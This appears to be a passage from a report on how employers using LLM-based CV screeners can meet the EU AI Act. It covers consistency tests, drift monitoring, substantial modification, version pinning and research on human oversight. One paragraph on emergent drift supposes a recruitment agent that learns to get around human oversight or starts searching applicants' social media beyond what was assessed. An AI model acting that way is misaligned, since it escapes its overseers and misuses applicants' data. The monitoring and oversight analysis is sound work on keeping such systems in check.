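> A test in January 2028 ran version 4.2 five times on each of 1,500 randomly selected CVs for office jobs, in English or German. It used the settings supplied to customers, with a pass mark of 70. Version 4.2 agreed with the majority verdict of three trained recruiters in 92% of runs (95% confidence interval 90.7% to 93.3%) and gave the same verdict in 97% of pairs of runs on the same CV (96.5% to 97.7%). The intervals were calculated by CV.

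A customer could repeat the test from this sentence. The first interval supports a promise of at least 90%. The second percentage gives per-case consistency, which the old declaration omitted. The words "calculated by CV" show that the firm did not count 7,500 runs as independent results. NAAIMES likewise recommends recording the model version and settings and reporting uncertainty.

The settings matter because the firm could make its test results look more consistent by lowering the temperature. Miller advises against doing this merely to reduce variation, since it changes the behaviour under study. If customers receive a system that uses random sampling, the firm has to test it that way.

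The sentence still leaves out how the system performs for particular groups and what share of applicants get a nearly random verdict. The firm could add that about 6% of the CVs received both verdicts within five runs, and explain where those CVs' scores fell.

### How reliable a monthly check is

An employer also has to decide when a change in its results is worth reporting. The monthly check described earlier uses 50 archived CVs and raises an alarm if more than five scores move by more than 3 points. If the system behaves exactly as declared, with 5% of scores moving that far, the check raises a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the months are independent, the employer has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

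The check is good at finding large changes but not small ones. If the share of scores that move by more than 3 points rises from 5% to 20%, the employer has a 95% chance of noticing in the first month. If the share doubles to 10%, the chance is 38%. With 200 CVs and an alarm at more than 16 movements of that size, the employer would notice a doubling nearly 80% of the time, with false alarms in about 2.5% of months. No recruiter has to judge these CVs, so the larger check adds little work beyond the extra runs.

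## When a change in behaviour makes it a different system in law

If the monthly check raises an alarm and a repeat the next day confirms it, the employer knows that the system's behaviour has changed, but not yet whether it is legally a different system. That depends on whether someone has made a substantial modification, which concerns changes to the system itself, while the check measures only changes in its scores. The scores are a poor guide to how much the system was modified, because a one-line edit to a prompt can change hundreds of them and a rewrite of half the software can change none.

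### The legal test

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification only if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance or modifies the intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), and Recital 128 describes the modified system as "a new AI system".

It is unclear when a change affects compliance. Suppose the software firm replaces its language model and the system's agreement with recruiters rises from 92% to 94%. On a narrow reading, the replacement doesn't affect compliance because the system still meets every requirement. On a broad reading, it does, because the test reports in the technical documentation describe a model the firm no longer uses.

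Recital 128 supports the broad reading. It refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. If a new operating system can count as such a change, a new language model, which produces the scores, presumably can too. But the recital is not binding, and on this reading almost any unplanned update could require a new assessment.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, warns against such a broad interpretation because it could discourage companies from improving their systems. He recommends that routine changes normally fall outside the rule. The paper is part of a series by CERRE, a think tank. Apple and Microsoft, both CERRE members, supported the work and would benefit from a narrow rule. Schnurr's concern is still reasonable, because a firm that faces a new assessment for every repair may leave known faults in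 place.

The European Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, but its *Article 96* gives no deadline for them. Schnurr suggests the guidelines include lists of changes that do and do not qualify, like the lists that already exist for medical device software.

### The older test for software updates

The concept comes from EU product law. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, is non-binding, but Nannini and colleagues report that market surveillance authorities rely heavily on it. Under the guide, a software update creates a new product only if it meets all three of its conditions, two of which differ noticeably from the AI Act.

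| | Blue Guide | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | The update changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate | The initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan the change |
| Effect | The nature of the hazard changes or the level of risk rises | The change affects compliance or modifies the intended purpose |
| Supply | Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service | The rule applies even if only the current deployer keeps using the system |

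A model swap that made the scores more accurate and created no new hazard would not make the system a new product under the Blue Guide, but it might under the AI Act, because Article 3(23) does not require an increase in risk. The Blue Guide's condition on supply also fits online services poorly, because the firm updates one installation and delivers nothing new to its customers, a problem that Article 43(4) of the AI Act avoids.

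Nannini and colleagues argue that the Blue Guide was written for separate events, such as firmware updates, while an agent's behaviour can shift gradually as it accumulates memories. They consider this mismatch the deepest tension in the current rules. It matters less for the CV scorer, because a model swap is a single event and the firm knows its date.

Schnurr explains that, under the Blue Guide, the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. After a model swap, the firm would have to test accuracy, consistency and bias again, but it could probably keep its evidence that recruiters can override a score.

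### Changes planned in advance

The simplest way for a firm to avoid a new assessment is to plan its updates before the first one. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change and its effect on performance at the initial assessment, and described both in the technical documentation. *Article 43*, a page on an unofficial website about the Act, reproduces the exception in full.

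The CV scorer does not learn in use, so the firm would rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition. A statement that "the language model may change from time to time" would hardly be enough, because it sets no limits on the new model's performance. A more convincing plan might read like this, with invented figures:

> The provider may replace the language model with a later version from the same developer. On the same 1,500 test CVs, the new version must agree with recruiters in at least 90% of runs and give the same verdict in at least 96% of pairs of runs. Agreement must not fall by more than 2 percentage points for women, men or applicants over 55.

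Under the Act, a provider can plan in advance for changes to a system that learns, even though nobody can yet assess its future state. The provider instead assesses the limits within which the system may change. A provider could do the same for a replacement model that does not exist yet, but it is uncertain whether an authority would accept such a plan for a complete change of model.

Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broad to make the initial assessment. A broad one costs more at the start but means fewer assessments later. It also helps the employer, because the instructions for use must list the planned changes.

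A planned update can still cause problems for systems and decisions that rely on the updated system's output. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's system for estimating surgical risk receives a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Two other systems use its risk scores, and their providers tested them with the old scores, so they may now perform worse even though nobody has changed them. Similarly, if an improved model gives most job applicants 4 points less, an employer's pass mark of 70 rejects people whom the old version would have let through, so the employer has to review the mark after every update.

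### Adaptation, learning and drift

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a system's behaviour can change without a conventional update.

**Anticipated adaptation** includes looking up documents, choosing from a documented set of tools, and using information from earlier in the same session. None of this changes the model's parameters. Such adaptation is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. A screener that looks up a foreign qualification and adjusts a score would normally count as anticipated adaptation.

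**Continued learning** changes the model itself, for example when the system trains on recruiters' decisions every month. The resulting changes may amount to a substantial modification unless the provider planned and tested them, which is the case the exception in Article 43(4) is meant to cover.

**Emergent drift** is the hardest kind of change to classify. An agent might find a new way to combine its tools, build up memories that gradually change its rankings, or learn to get around human oversight. Suppose a recruitment agent with access to web search starts looking up applicants' social media profiles. Nobody edited the software, but the agent now uses information that the provider never assessed. Whether this is "a change to an AI system" is debatable, but it probably is, at least when the agent's stored memory caused it, since that memory is part of the system.

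Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends largely on the provider's documentation. The same monthly training can be a planned change for one firm and a substantial modification for another. This different treatment has some justification, because the firm with the plan has also had to test what the training does.

Nannini and colleagues argue that nobody can tell drift from ordinary variation without saved versions of the system. If so, nobody could measure without them whether a substantial modification under the Act had occurred.

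Repeated tests can reveal a change in behaviour even if the firm has not saved earlier versions. But the definition in Article 3(23) also requires a change to the system that the provider did not plan, and test results cannot establish that. A fall in scores in May is enough to raise the legal question. To answer it, the firm needs to know whether it changed the prompt in April, the developer changed the model, or the agent's memory grew, and saved versions are most useful for finding this out.

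### A rebuilt document index

Paul and Nandy illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot that gives advice related to creditworthiness. The company assesses its conformity at launch. Three weeks later, the company rebuilds the index of documents that the chatbot searches, without changing the language model, and the rate of made-up content in the chatbot's answers rises from 4% to 9%. The company does not reassess conformity because, according to Paul and Nandy, the change does not reach the threshold for a substantial modification.

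That conclusion seems wrong, or at least too quick. Article 3(23) refers to the AI system, and the index is part of the system, though not of the model. An error rate that more than doubles could easily affect compliance with the accuracy requirement. The company may have planned to rebuild the index, but it presumably did not plan for 9% of answers to contain made-up content. The law can cover this case, but the company's procedure failed because it checked only for changes to the model.

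To catch such changes, Paul and Nandy propose monitoring five signals:

- a shift in the overall pattern of outputs over the past 24 hours
- a difference between the current document collection and the one at the time of the assessment
- an edit to the prompt template
- a change to an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the model
- a new ability, which the company looks for every month

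The response depends on the severity of the change. The lowest tier triggers automated robustness tests within four hours. The middle tier adds a manual risk review within 48 hours. A new ability leads to a full reassessment of conformity, which goes further than the Act requires because a new ability might not affect the system's compliance or intended purpose.

Some of these signals would raise many false alarms in CV screening. The comparison of document collections uses a digital fingerprint, which changes even if someone only corrects a spelling mistake. The pattern of outputs also depends on the applicants, so if the employer advertises for accountants one week and receptionists the next, the scores may shift although the system has stayed the same.

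ETSI, a European standards body, has published a framework for assessing conformity through continuous auditing, TS 104 008 (2026). Continuous auditing means collecting evidence repeatedly during use instead of relying on one assessment before launch. Paul and Nandy note that the specification defines no triggers specific to language models. It is also not a harmonised standard, so following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity. A firm could still use it to organise its tests, but would have to choose its own thresholds.

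### Separating a lasting change from chance

A fixed test set avoids the problem of changing applicants. The employer reruns the same CVs and job descriptions on a schedule, with the same settings. The employer must make sure that the system scores them afresh instead of returning stored answers.

A larger test set makes it easier to distinguish a real change in behaviour from chance. If the invented chatbot answered 100 fixed questions before and after the new index, its errors would rise from four to nine. Chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in seven. With 500 questions, the errors would rise from 20 to 45, a gap that chance would produce less than once in 500 comparisons. Chance is also unlikely to explain the similar rise in Paul and Nandy's real case study.

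Control limits turn this reasoning into a routine. They are the boundaries within which a result should stay if nothing has changed, and factories have used them for about a century. The employer could set them as follows:

1. Score 50 archived CVs ten times each during the first two weeks, at different times of day, because the load on the server can affect the results.
2. Calculate the average score of all 50 CVs for each of the ten rounds, and the standard deviation of those averages.
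3. Set the limits three standard deviations above and below the overall average.
4. Score the 50 CVs once a month, and repeat the round the next day if the average is outside the limits.

If the firm's declared spread of 3 points is correct and the CVs vary independently, the standard deviation is about 1.1 points for a single score and about 0.15 points for the average of 50 scores. The limits would then be about half a point on either side. A new model that lowered every score by one point would almost certainly trigger an alarm in the first month. The simpler check, which counts movements of more than 3 points, would detect the same change only about 38% of the time.

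False alarms would occur in about 3% of years. At the invented price of 5 cents a run, the 500 initial runs would cost €25.

However, the average can miss changes that cancel out. If a new version gave half the CVs 3 points more and the other half 3 points less, the average would stay the same. The count of large movements would reveal this, since about 25 of the 50 scores would exceed the limit. An employer should therefore use both measures. It could also calculate a separate average for CVs with career breaks, although a smaller group needs wider limits.

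Repeating the test the next day helps to distinguish a real change from chance. A bad result caused by chance will rarely occur twice in a row, while a new model will give similar results both times. A temporary fault may also disappear overnight. Such a fault is not drift, but the employer may still need to rescore the applicants it affected.

### How large the changes can be

The CV-scoring experiment by Ul Haq and colleagues suggests that a firm switching from GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6 Luna, perhaps to save money, would almost triple the spread of its scores. Both models come from OpenAI, so staying with the same developer does not guarantee similar behaviour. However, the experiment compared two models on sale, so it does not show how much a typical update changes.

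*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that agents built on newer models are not reliably more consistent than those built on older ones. A firm that upgrades its model to improve accuracy therefore cannot assume that its old consistency figure still holds.

Agents can also change without an update. Rath's Agent Stability Index, from the study of multi-agent systems that Nannini and colleagues cite, tracks changes in meaning, coordination between agents and behaviour. The agents in that study did not get worse at a steady rate. If this is typical, a provider should not test less often after three stable months, because they are little evidence of how the system will behave in the fourth. However, one study with its own new index is limited evidence, and a CV scorer without a memory has much less opportunity to drift.

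### Pinning a version

The employer can prevent many unexpected changes with a contract that requires version pinning, which means that a customer keeps using one specified version until it agrees to move. The software firm must first pin the language model with the model's developer, because otherwise it can't promise the employer a stable system. The contract should also cover the prompt, the settings and any document collection, since changing any of these can change the scores even when the model is pinned.

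A version cannot stay pinned forever, because developers retire old models and a firm may have to repair a security flaw quickly. The contract therefore also needs a clause on update notices. A useful notice would give the date and nature of the change, the results of the same tests before and after, and the firm's reasons for treating the change as planned, minor or substantial. The employer could also ask for both versions to be available for a few weeks, so that it can run its own test set on each.

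The date of the change also affects fairness. If the firm changes the model while a vacancy is open, different systems will score early and late applicants, and the scores may not be comparable. An employer could ask the firm to wait until the vacancy closes, or rescore everyone with the new version.

Schnurr describes how providers often test an update by sending some users to the new version at random while the others keep the old one. A contract should address this practice too, because in CV screening two applicants for the same job could get scores from different models. The employer's checks would also be misleading, because a resubmitted CV might reach a different version and the difference in scores would look like run-to-run variability. Logging the version used for every run would reveal the cause.

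Such a test may also raise legal problems. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows tests of high-risk systems on real people under conditions that include a testing plan, registration and informed consent. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a trial within an existing service counts as research or as deployment of the modified system. Such a trial is hard to defend as research when applicants lose interviews because of the new version's scores.

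### Who has to act

When the employer detects a change it did not make, its main task is to tell the software firm, and it need not classify the change first. The firm has the technical documentation and knows which changes it planned, so it must decide whether the modification is substantial and, if so, carry out the new assessment. The employer also has a separate duty to stop using a system that may present a risk, whatever the firm decides.

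Information may flow less easily in the other direction. Schnurr observes that the Act contains little on how companies should notify each other of modifications. The firm must keep its instructions for use correct, so it should have to revise them when accuracy or consistency changes, but a revised web page is easy to miss. The developer's duty to inform the firm depends mostly on the written agreement under Article 25(4). If that agreement does not mention updates, the firm may learn of a new model from its own tests or from a customer.

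The firm also needs a rule for small changes that add up. Suppose its system starts at 92% agreement with recruiters, and the firm accepts any update that lowers agreement by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Three updates that each lowered it by one point would all pass, but agreement would then be 89%, below the declared 90%. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodic reviews of whether a series of minor updates has become substantial. Firms can already do much of this by comparing each new version with the one they originally assessed rather than the previous one. Article 3(23) supports that method because it refers to the "initial conformity assessment".

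A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so responsibility shifts to the employer if it made the change itself. Schnurr gives the example of an HR department that regularly retrains its screening system on the past twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for this retraining and set limits, the employer can probably remain a deployer. Without such a plan, the employer would have to show that the retraining did not affect compliance, which is difficult without the vendor's test data.

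In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer uses a recruitment system assessed for entry-level shop jobs to fill all its vacancies. The software stays the same, and he considers it unclear when such wider use modifies the intended purpose. Either way, the retailer would be using the system outside its instructions.

### When a model swap ends the exemption

A system that came onto the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules only until its design changes significantly, and a change of model can be such a change. According to recital 39 of the EU's amending Regulation, the provider must then comply fully with those rules, including conformity assessment.

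The Act does not define "significant change". Recital 177 calls it "equivalent in substance" to substantial modification, which suggests that the same test applies. But that test compares the change with an initial conformity assessment, and an exempt system may never have had one. Without that assessment, the firm has no approved plan to point to, however carefully it prepared the update. It is also odd to ask whether a change affects compliance with requirements that the system did not have to meet.

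A workable approach is to compare the two versions on the matters the requirements cover, such as accuracy, robustness and bias. If the firm moves to a different model and the scores change noticeably, the exemption has very probably ended, because the model is the part of the design that evaluates applicants. The firm might argue that the model is only a supplier's component and that the firm's own prompt, criteria and interface are unchanged. This argument is stronger if the new model produces nearly identical results on a large test set, but relying on it would still be a risk, because recital 39 requires an unchanged design.

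To show that it is still exempt, the firm would need test results from before and after the change, which an exempt firm does not have to keep. It also has a reason to make any large change before 2 December 2027, because only later changes can end the exemption. After that date, it may prefer to keep an outdated model for as long as the developer offers it, even if a newer one would be better for applicants.

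The employer's duties would also begin with the update, and Article 111(2) provides no extra time to prepare. An employer that relies on the exemption should ask for several months' notice of any change of model and have its oversight, monitoring and log storage ready before the new version goes live.

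## Whether human oversight catches inconsistent outputs

Human review is a common answer to variable outputs. The Act requires deployers to assign people who can overrule an output. The University of Washington (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

A recruiter normally sees only one score. On Tuesday the screen shows 67 and a short justification, but not the 72 from Monday's run. The recruiter can judge whether the applicant is good, but not whether the score is typical. The justification is little help because it comes from the same run. Roy and colleagues also found that the reasons language models gave for their verdicts on CVs often did not match those verdicts.

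Recruiters who read from the top of the list also correct CVs ranked too high by chance in a given run more often than those ranked too low, because they rarely open CVs further down.

A recruiter can therefore correct an unlucky score only by reading the CV and deciding that it deserves a different one. Researchers have tested how well people correct outputs with planted errors and biases. They did not vary the output from run to run, so their results are only indirect evidence about variability.

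### Experiments with recruiters

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In summer 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a paid task, such as adding up numbers for five minutes. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

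The researchers split the professionals into three groups. One group (460 people) decided alone. Another (474) got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third (477) got them from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. The recommendations still influenced their choices. People who decided alone favoured women, those advised by the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those advised by the generic AI favoured men. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone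 is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The participants often overruled the AI, but oversight catches errors only if people overrule bad outputs more often than good ones.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people followed recommendations much more closely. In the experiment, 528 people worked through 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each, they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with similar qualifications, and the fifth was unqualified, to disguise the study's purpose. Participants who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose evenly between the groups. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time.

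The results may differ because Wilson and colleagues made their four serious candidates almost equal, so participants had little reason to disagree with the AI. The Italian and German professionals could see differences in education, income and interview results, and had just written down their own preferences. Neither experiment tested this explanation. If it is right, recruiters would be most inclined to accept a score in the cases where another run might have reversed it, because scores flip mostly for applicants near the pass mark, who are often hard to tell apart.

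Overruling a system more often does not by itself improve decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a job test's recommendations tended to make worse hires.

### Experiments with doctors and officials

Medical experiments show more clearly whether people catch errors, because the researchers usually know the right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical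 adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7.

All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Consulting the model was voluntary, and about 70% of them chose to, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's summary service. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced automation bias somewhat, but it clearly did not eliminate it. This matters because the Act relies partly on overseers being aware of that bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes this as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight.

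Explanations do not reliably solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment in which biased AI advice made doctors less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar result with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, whose accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. A fluent justification beside a CV score could have the same effect.

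In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before seeing the AI's estimate. They then moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of those cases they corrected a mistake, and in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, they replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

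In public services, researchers often know only how frequently officials agree with a system. An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. This rate alone doesn't show that the police trusted VioGén blindly, because a perfect overseer would also agree 95% of the time with a system that was right 95% of the time. The EDPS's Polish example is easier to interpret. Between 2014 and 2019, job centre advisers were formally allowed to change an algorithm's classification of unemployed people, but they had heavy workloads and unclear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

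### When oversight helped

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the most relevant success, in a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors and six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, averaged from the ratings of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the doctors saw both kinds of information together, the trial does not show which one helped. Still, a warning about a particular case is the closest these experiments come to a warning that a score is unstable.

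Other good results are weaker evidence that people catch errors. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI assistance raised pathologists' overall accuracy and turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 0.6% of observations. The pathologists may have been good at spotting the AI's mistakes, or the AI may have made few. *AI Consilium* also reports a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion. But doctors with AI did not outperform the AI alone, though they should have if they had caught its errors without adding their own.

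Recruiters can also benefit from AI. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) ran two field experiments in which some shortlists drew on reports from AI interviews and others only on CVs. The final interviewers did not know which list each candidate came from. Candidates from the AI-informed lists passed 17.5 percentage points more often in one experiment (standard error 8.5 points) and 20 points more often in the other (standard error 11.8 points), though the larger effect could be due to chance. Some of the researchers work for the recruitment platform. The gains came mainly from new information about candidates, which a score calculated from the CV does not provide.

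The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight: a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and the intention to protect the people affected. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* adds a fifth, sufficient time. An employer can meet most of these conditions through good management, but a recruiter who sees only one run of the system still lacks relevant information, even with ample time and authority.

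### Three ways to arrange oversight

Paul and Nandy sort a system's actions into three oversight modes, according to how independently the system acts and how serious the consequences are.

| Mode | How it works | Suitable actions | Example in recruitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before action (synchronous) | The system waits until a person agrees | Irreversible ones | Rejecting an applicant |
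| Review afterwards (asynchronous) | The system acts, and a person reviews the action by a deadline | Reversible ones with moderate risk | Booking an interview |
| Sampled review (statistical) | The system acts alone, and people check a sample | Presumably routine, low-risk ones | Confirming receipt of applications |

An employer can reverse a rejection by inviting the applicant later, but only until someone else gets the job, so a review after that comes too late. A rank too low for recruiters to reach is in effect a rejection, so it needs the same oversight.

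Approval before action, which looks like the safest mode of oversight, depends on reviewers paying attention. The EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when a system rarely makes obvious mistakes. A recruiter who has to approve 200 rejections in an afternoon may soon stop opening the CVs. Paul and Nandy include a check that compares the number of reviewers with the length of their queue, which would detect an unmanageable workload but wouldn't show whether reviewers examine each case carefully.

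Sampled review can estimate how often the system goes wrong. It does not protect people outside the sample, and the harm may already have happened by the time a reviewer finds an error. The EDPS therefore recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Running a variable system several times on the same input is one way to find those cases.

### Repeated runs as a trigger for review

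The system scores each CV several times, and a recruiter reads every CV that passes some runs and fails others. If an applicant passes each run with probability p, the chance that n runs disagree is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ, which extends the earlier formula for two runs.

| Applicant's chance of passing on each run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.8% |
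| 70% | 42% | 63% | 83% | 97% |
| 90% | 18% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 99% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |

Running the system five times per applicant reveals inconsistent results for nearly everyone with a 50% chance of passing, but for fewer than half of those with a 90% chance. That seems acceptable, because most applicants with a 90% chance pass anyway.

The cost is modest at the invented prices used earlier, 5 cents for a run and €5 for a recruiter's judgement. With 300 applicants, running every CV five times costs €75, compared with €15 for running each once. If 6% of CVs get both verdicts, as in the sample declaration for the instructions for use, recruiters read 18 of them for €90. The employer then pays €150 more than for single runs, whereas having recruiters judge all 300 CVs would cost €1,500. The employer could reduce the cost further by repeating runs only for CVs that score near the pass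 mark.

The method works less well for very short lists. GPT-6 Luna's top-five lists changed so much from run to run that the employer might have to review as many people as the shortlist holds.

The recruiter should read a flagged CV before seeing any of its scores. The EDPS notes that some radiologists already make a first judgement before they see the AI's. It also describes a "four-eyes" arrangement in which two people assess a case independently. This might be worthwhile for flagged CVs, since recruiters can be inconsistent about borderline applicants too.

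### Errors that every run repeats

Comparing repeated runs does not reveal errors that a system makes every time. If it always marks down applicants with career breaks, all five runs reject them and no recruiter reads their CVs. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study went along with this kind of consistent bias.

In the same declaration, the system disagreed with the recruiters' verdict in 8% of runs. If half the runs on the CVs with mixed verdicts were wrong, those errors account for 3 of the 8 percentage points, and the other 5 come from CVs that got the same wrong verdict every time. The method would miss those CVs, which belong to about 15 of every 300 applicants. Even if recruiters judged every flagged CV correctly, accuracy would rise only from 92% to 95%.

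Identical reruns also don't reveal errors that depend on how the employer presents the CVs, such as the order effect that Roy and colleagues found in comparisons of two CVs. If every run uses the same order, this effect may favour the same person each time, and the agreement looks like certainty. A system that compares CVs should therefore swap their order in half of the runs.

To find consistent errors, the employer needs a judgement that does not come from the same model. A recruiter could read a random sample of CVs on which all runs agreed, without seeing the scores. If about 5% of those verdicts were wrong, a sample of 50 would have a better than 90% chance of including at least one error. The employer could also flag disagreements with a model from a different family, as in the traffic-light trial, although models trained on similar text may share faults.

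### What to ask the provider

Most of these measures require changes to the software, so the employer depends on the provider to build them. Punzi and colleagues have drawn up 488 questions about AI recruitment systems, based on Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV. The questions are meant for providers, but an employer can ask many of them before it signs a contract. The questions below are paraphrased, and the answers are invented.

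| Question | A useful answer for a variable CV screener |
| --- | --- |
| Do overseers see a set of alternative outputs or a single prediction? | The screen shows the range of scores over five runs |
| How do users learn that two candidates' scores do not differ significantly? | Applicants whose scores are too close to separate share a rank |
| Can the system withhold an output when it is very uncertain? | It gives no verdict if the runs fall on both sides of the pass mark |
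| If several people review a case, what happens when they disagree? | A manager reads the CV and decides |
| If another company's model writes the explanations, how does the provider deal with the risk that they are unreliable? | It tests whether the reasons match the scores, and reports how often they do not |
| How does the system record decisions to overrule it? | The log keeps every score and the recruiter's decision |

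Punzi and colleagues also ask providers what evidence shows that their measures against over-reliance work, such as results from usability tests. This may be the most important question, because plausible measures such as training and explanations have often fallen short in experiments. Their toolkit sets no pass mark for the answers, and they have not yet evaluated it with users in real recruitment.

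If the provider has no such evidence, the employer can collect some itself. Airport security software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans and records whether staff notice them. An employer could similarly add ten fictitious CVs from strong applicants to its lists over several vacancies, give them artificially low scores, and count how many of those scores the recruiters override. The software firm would have to let it set the scores. If recruiters overrode only two of the ten, the 95% interval for their success rate would run from about 6% to 51%. Though wide, that range would be enough to refute a claim that recruiters catch well over half of such scores.

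## How a deployer can show compliance to an authority

A provider can rely on harmonised standards to show that its system conforms, but a deployer has no equivalent. The presumption of conformity in Article 40(1) covers only a high-risk system's compliance with Articles 8 to 15. A deployer's duties under Article 26 concern its own conduct, such as whether an employer gives recruiters enough time to read low-ranked CVs, so a software standard cannot show that the deployer has met them.

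The European Union's amending Regulation of July 2026 requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I together. The new text mentions a presumption of conformity with obligations in Section 3 of Chapter III, which includes Article 26. A future standard could therefore cover deployers in theory, but it would be for products such as medical devices. An employer that screens CVs would get no help from it and has to prove its conduct with its own records.

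### Where the standards stand

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The table lists the latest known stage of each document, and some drafts may have reached a later stage since.

| Standard | Subject | Status | Use to the employer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286 | The provider's quality management (Article 17) | Final, and cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 | Asking whether the provider follows it |
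| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Draft, before public enquiry in February 2026 | Asking how the provider assessed risks to applicants' rights |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | Draft in early 2026 | Deciding what recruiters should see on screen |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Draft in January 2026 | Choosing metrics for an acceptance test |
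| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | International draft in 2025 | Listing the log fields a contract should require |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management systems for organisations that develop or use AI | Published in 2023 | Organising the employer's own controls |

*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026. The extent of the citation's legal effect is unclear, because Article 40(1) mentions only the requirements in Section 2, while the duty to have a quality management system, which the standard addresses, is in Section 3. Recital 21 of the amending Regulation refers to a presumption covering "requirements or obligations", so legislators probably assumed that the presumption would apply to this duty. For the employer, the citation mainly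 means that a careful provider can now follow a recognised procedure for testing its system and handling complaints, but a provider could do so and still sell a system whose scores vary widely.

The draft standard on risk management may be the most relevant to job applicants. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that the drafters finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, but that a revised scope still needs approval. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly addresses the needs of vulnerable people. An employer could ask the software firm whether its risk assessment also covers these risks and needs.

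Outsiders find it hard to follow the development of EU standards for AI. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

ISO/IEC 42001 suits an employer better because it also applies to organisations that only use AI. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, an article on a German data protection site, considers it alongside EN 18286 as possible evidence under the Act. An employer can have its management system certified, which would help show that it assigns responsibilities and reviews its procedures. But ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, and an auditor who checks procedures may not test whether the same CV gets the same score twice.

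### Official guidance for deployers

The Commission has not yet published the guidelines on Article 26 that the amended Article 96 requires. The plan in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* was to develop them during 2026, but no draft seems to have appeared by early December. Article 96 sets no deadline.

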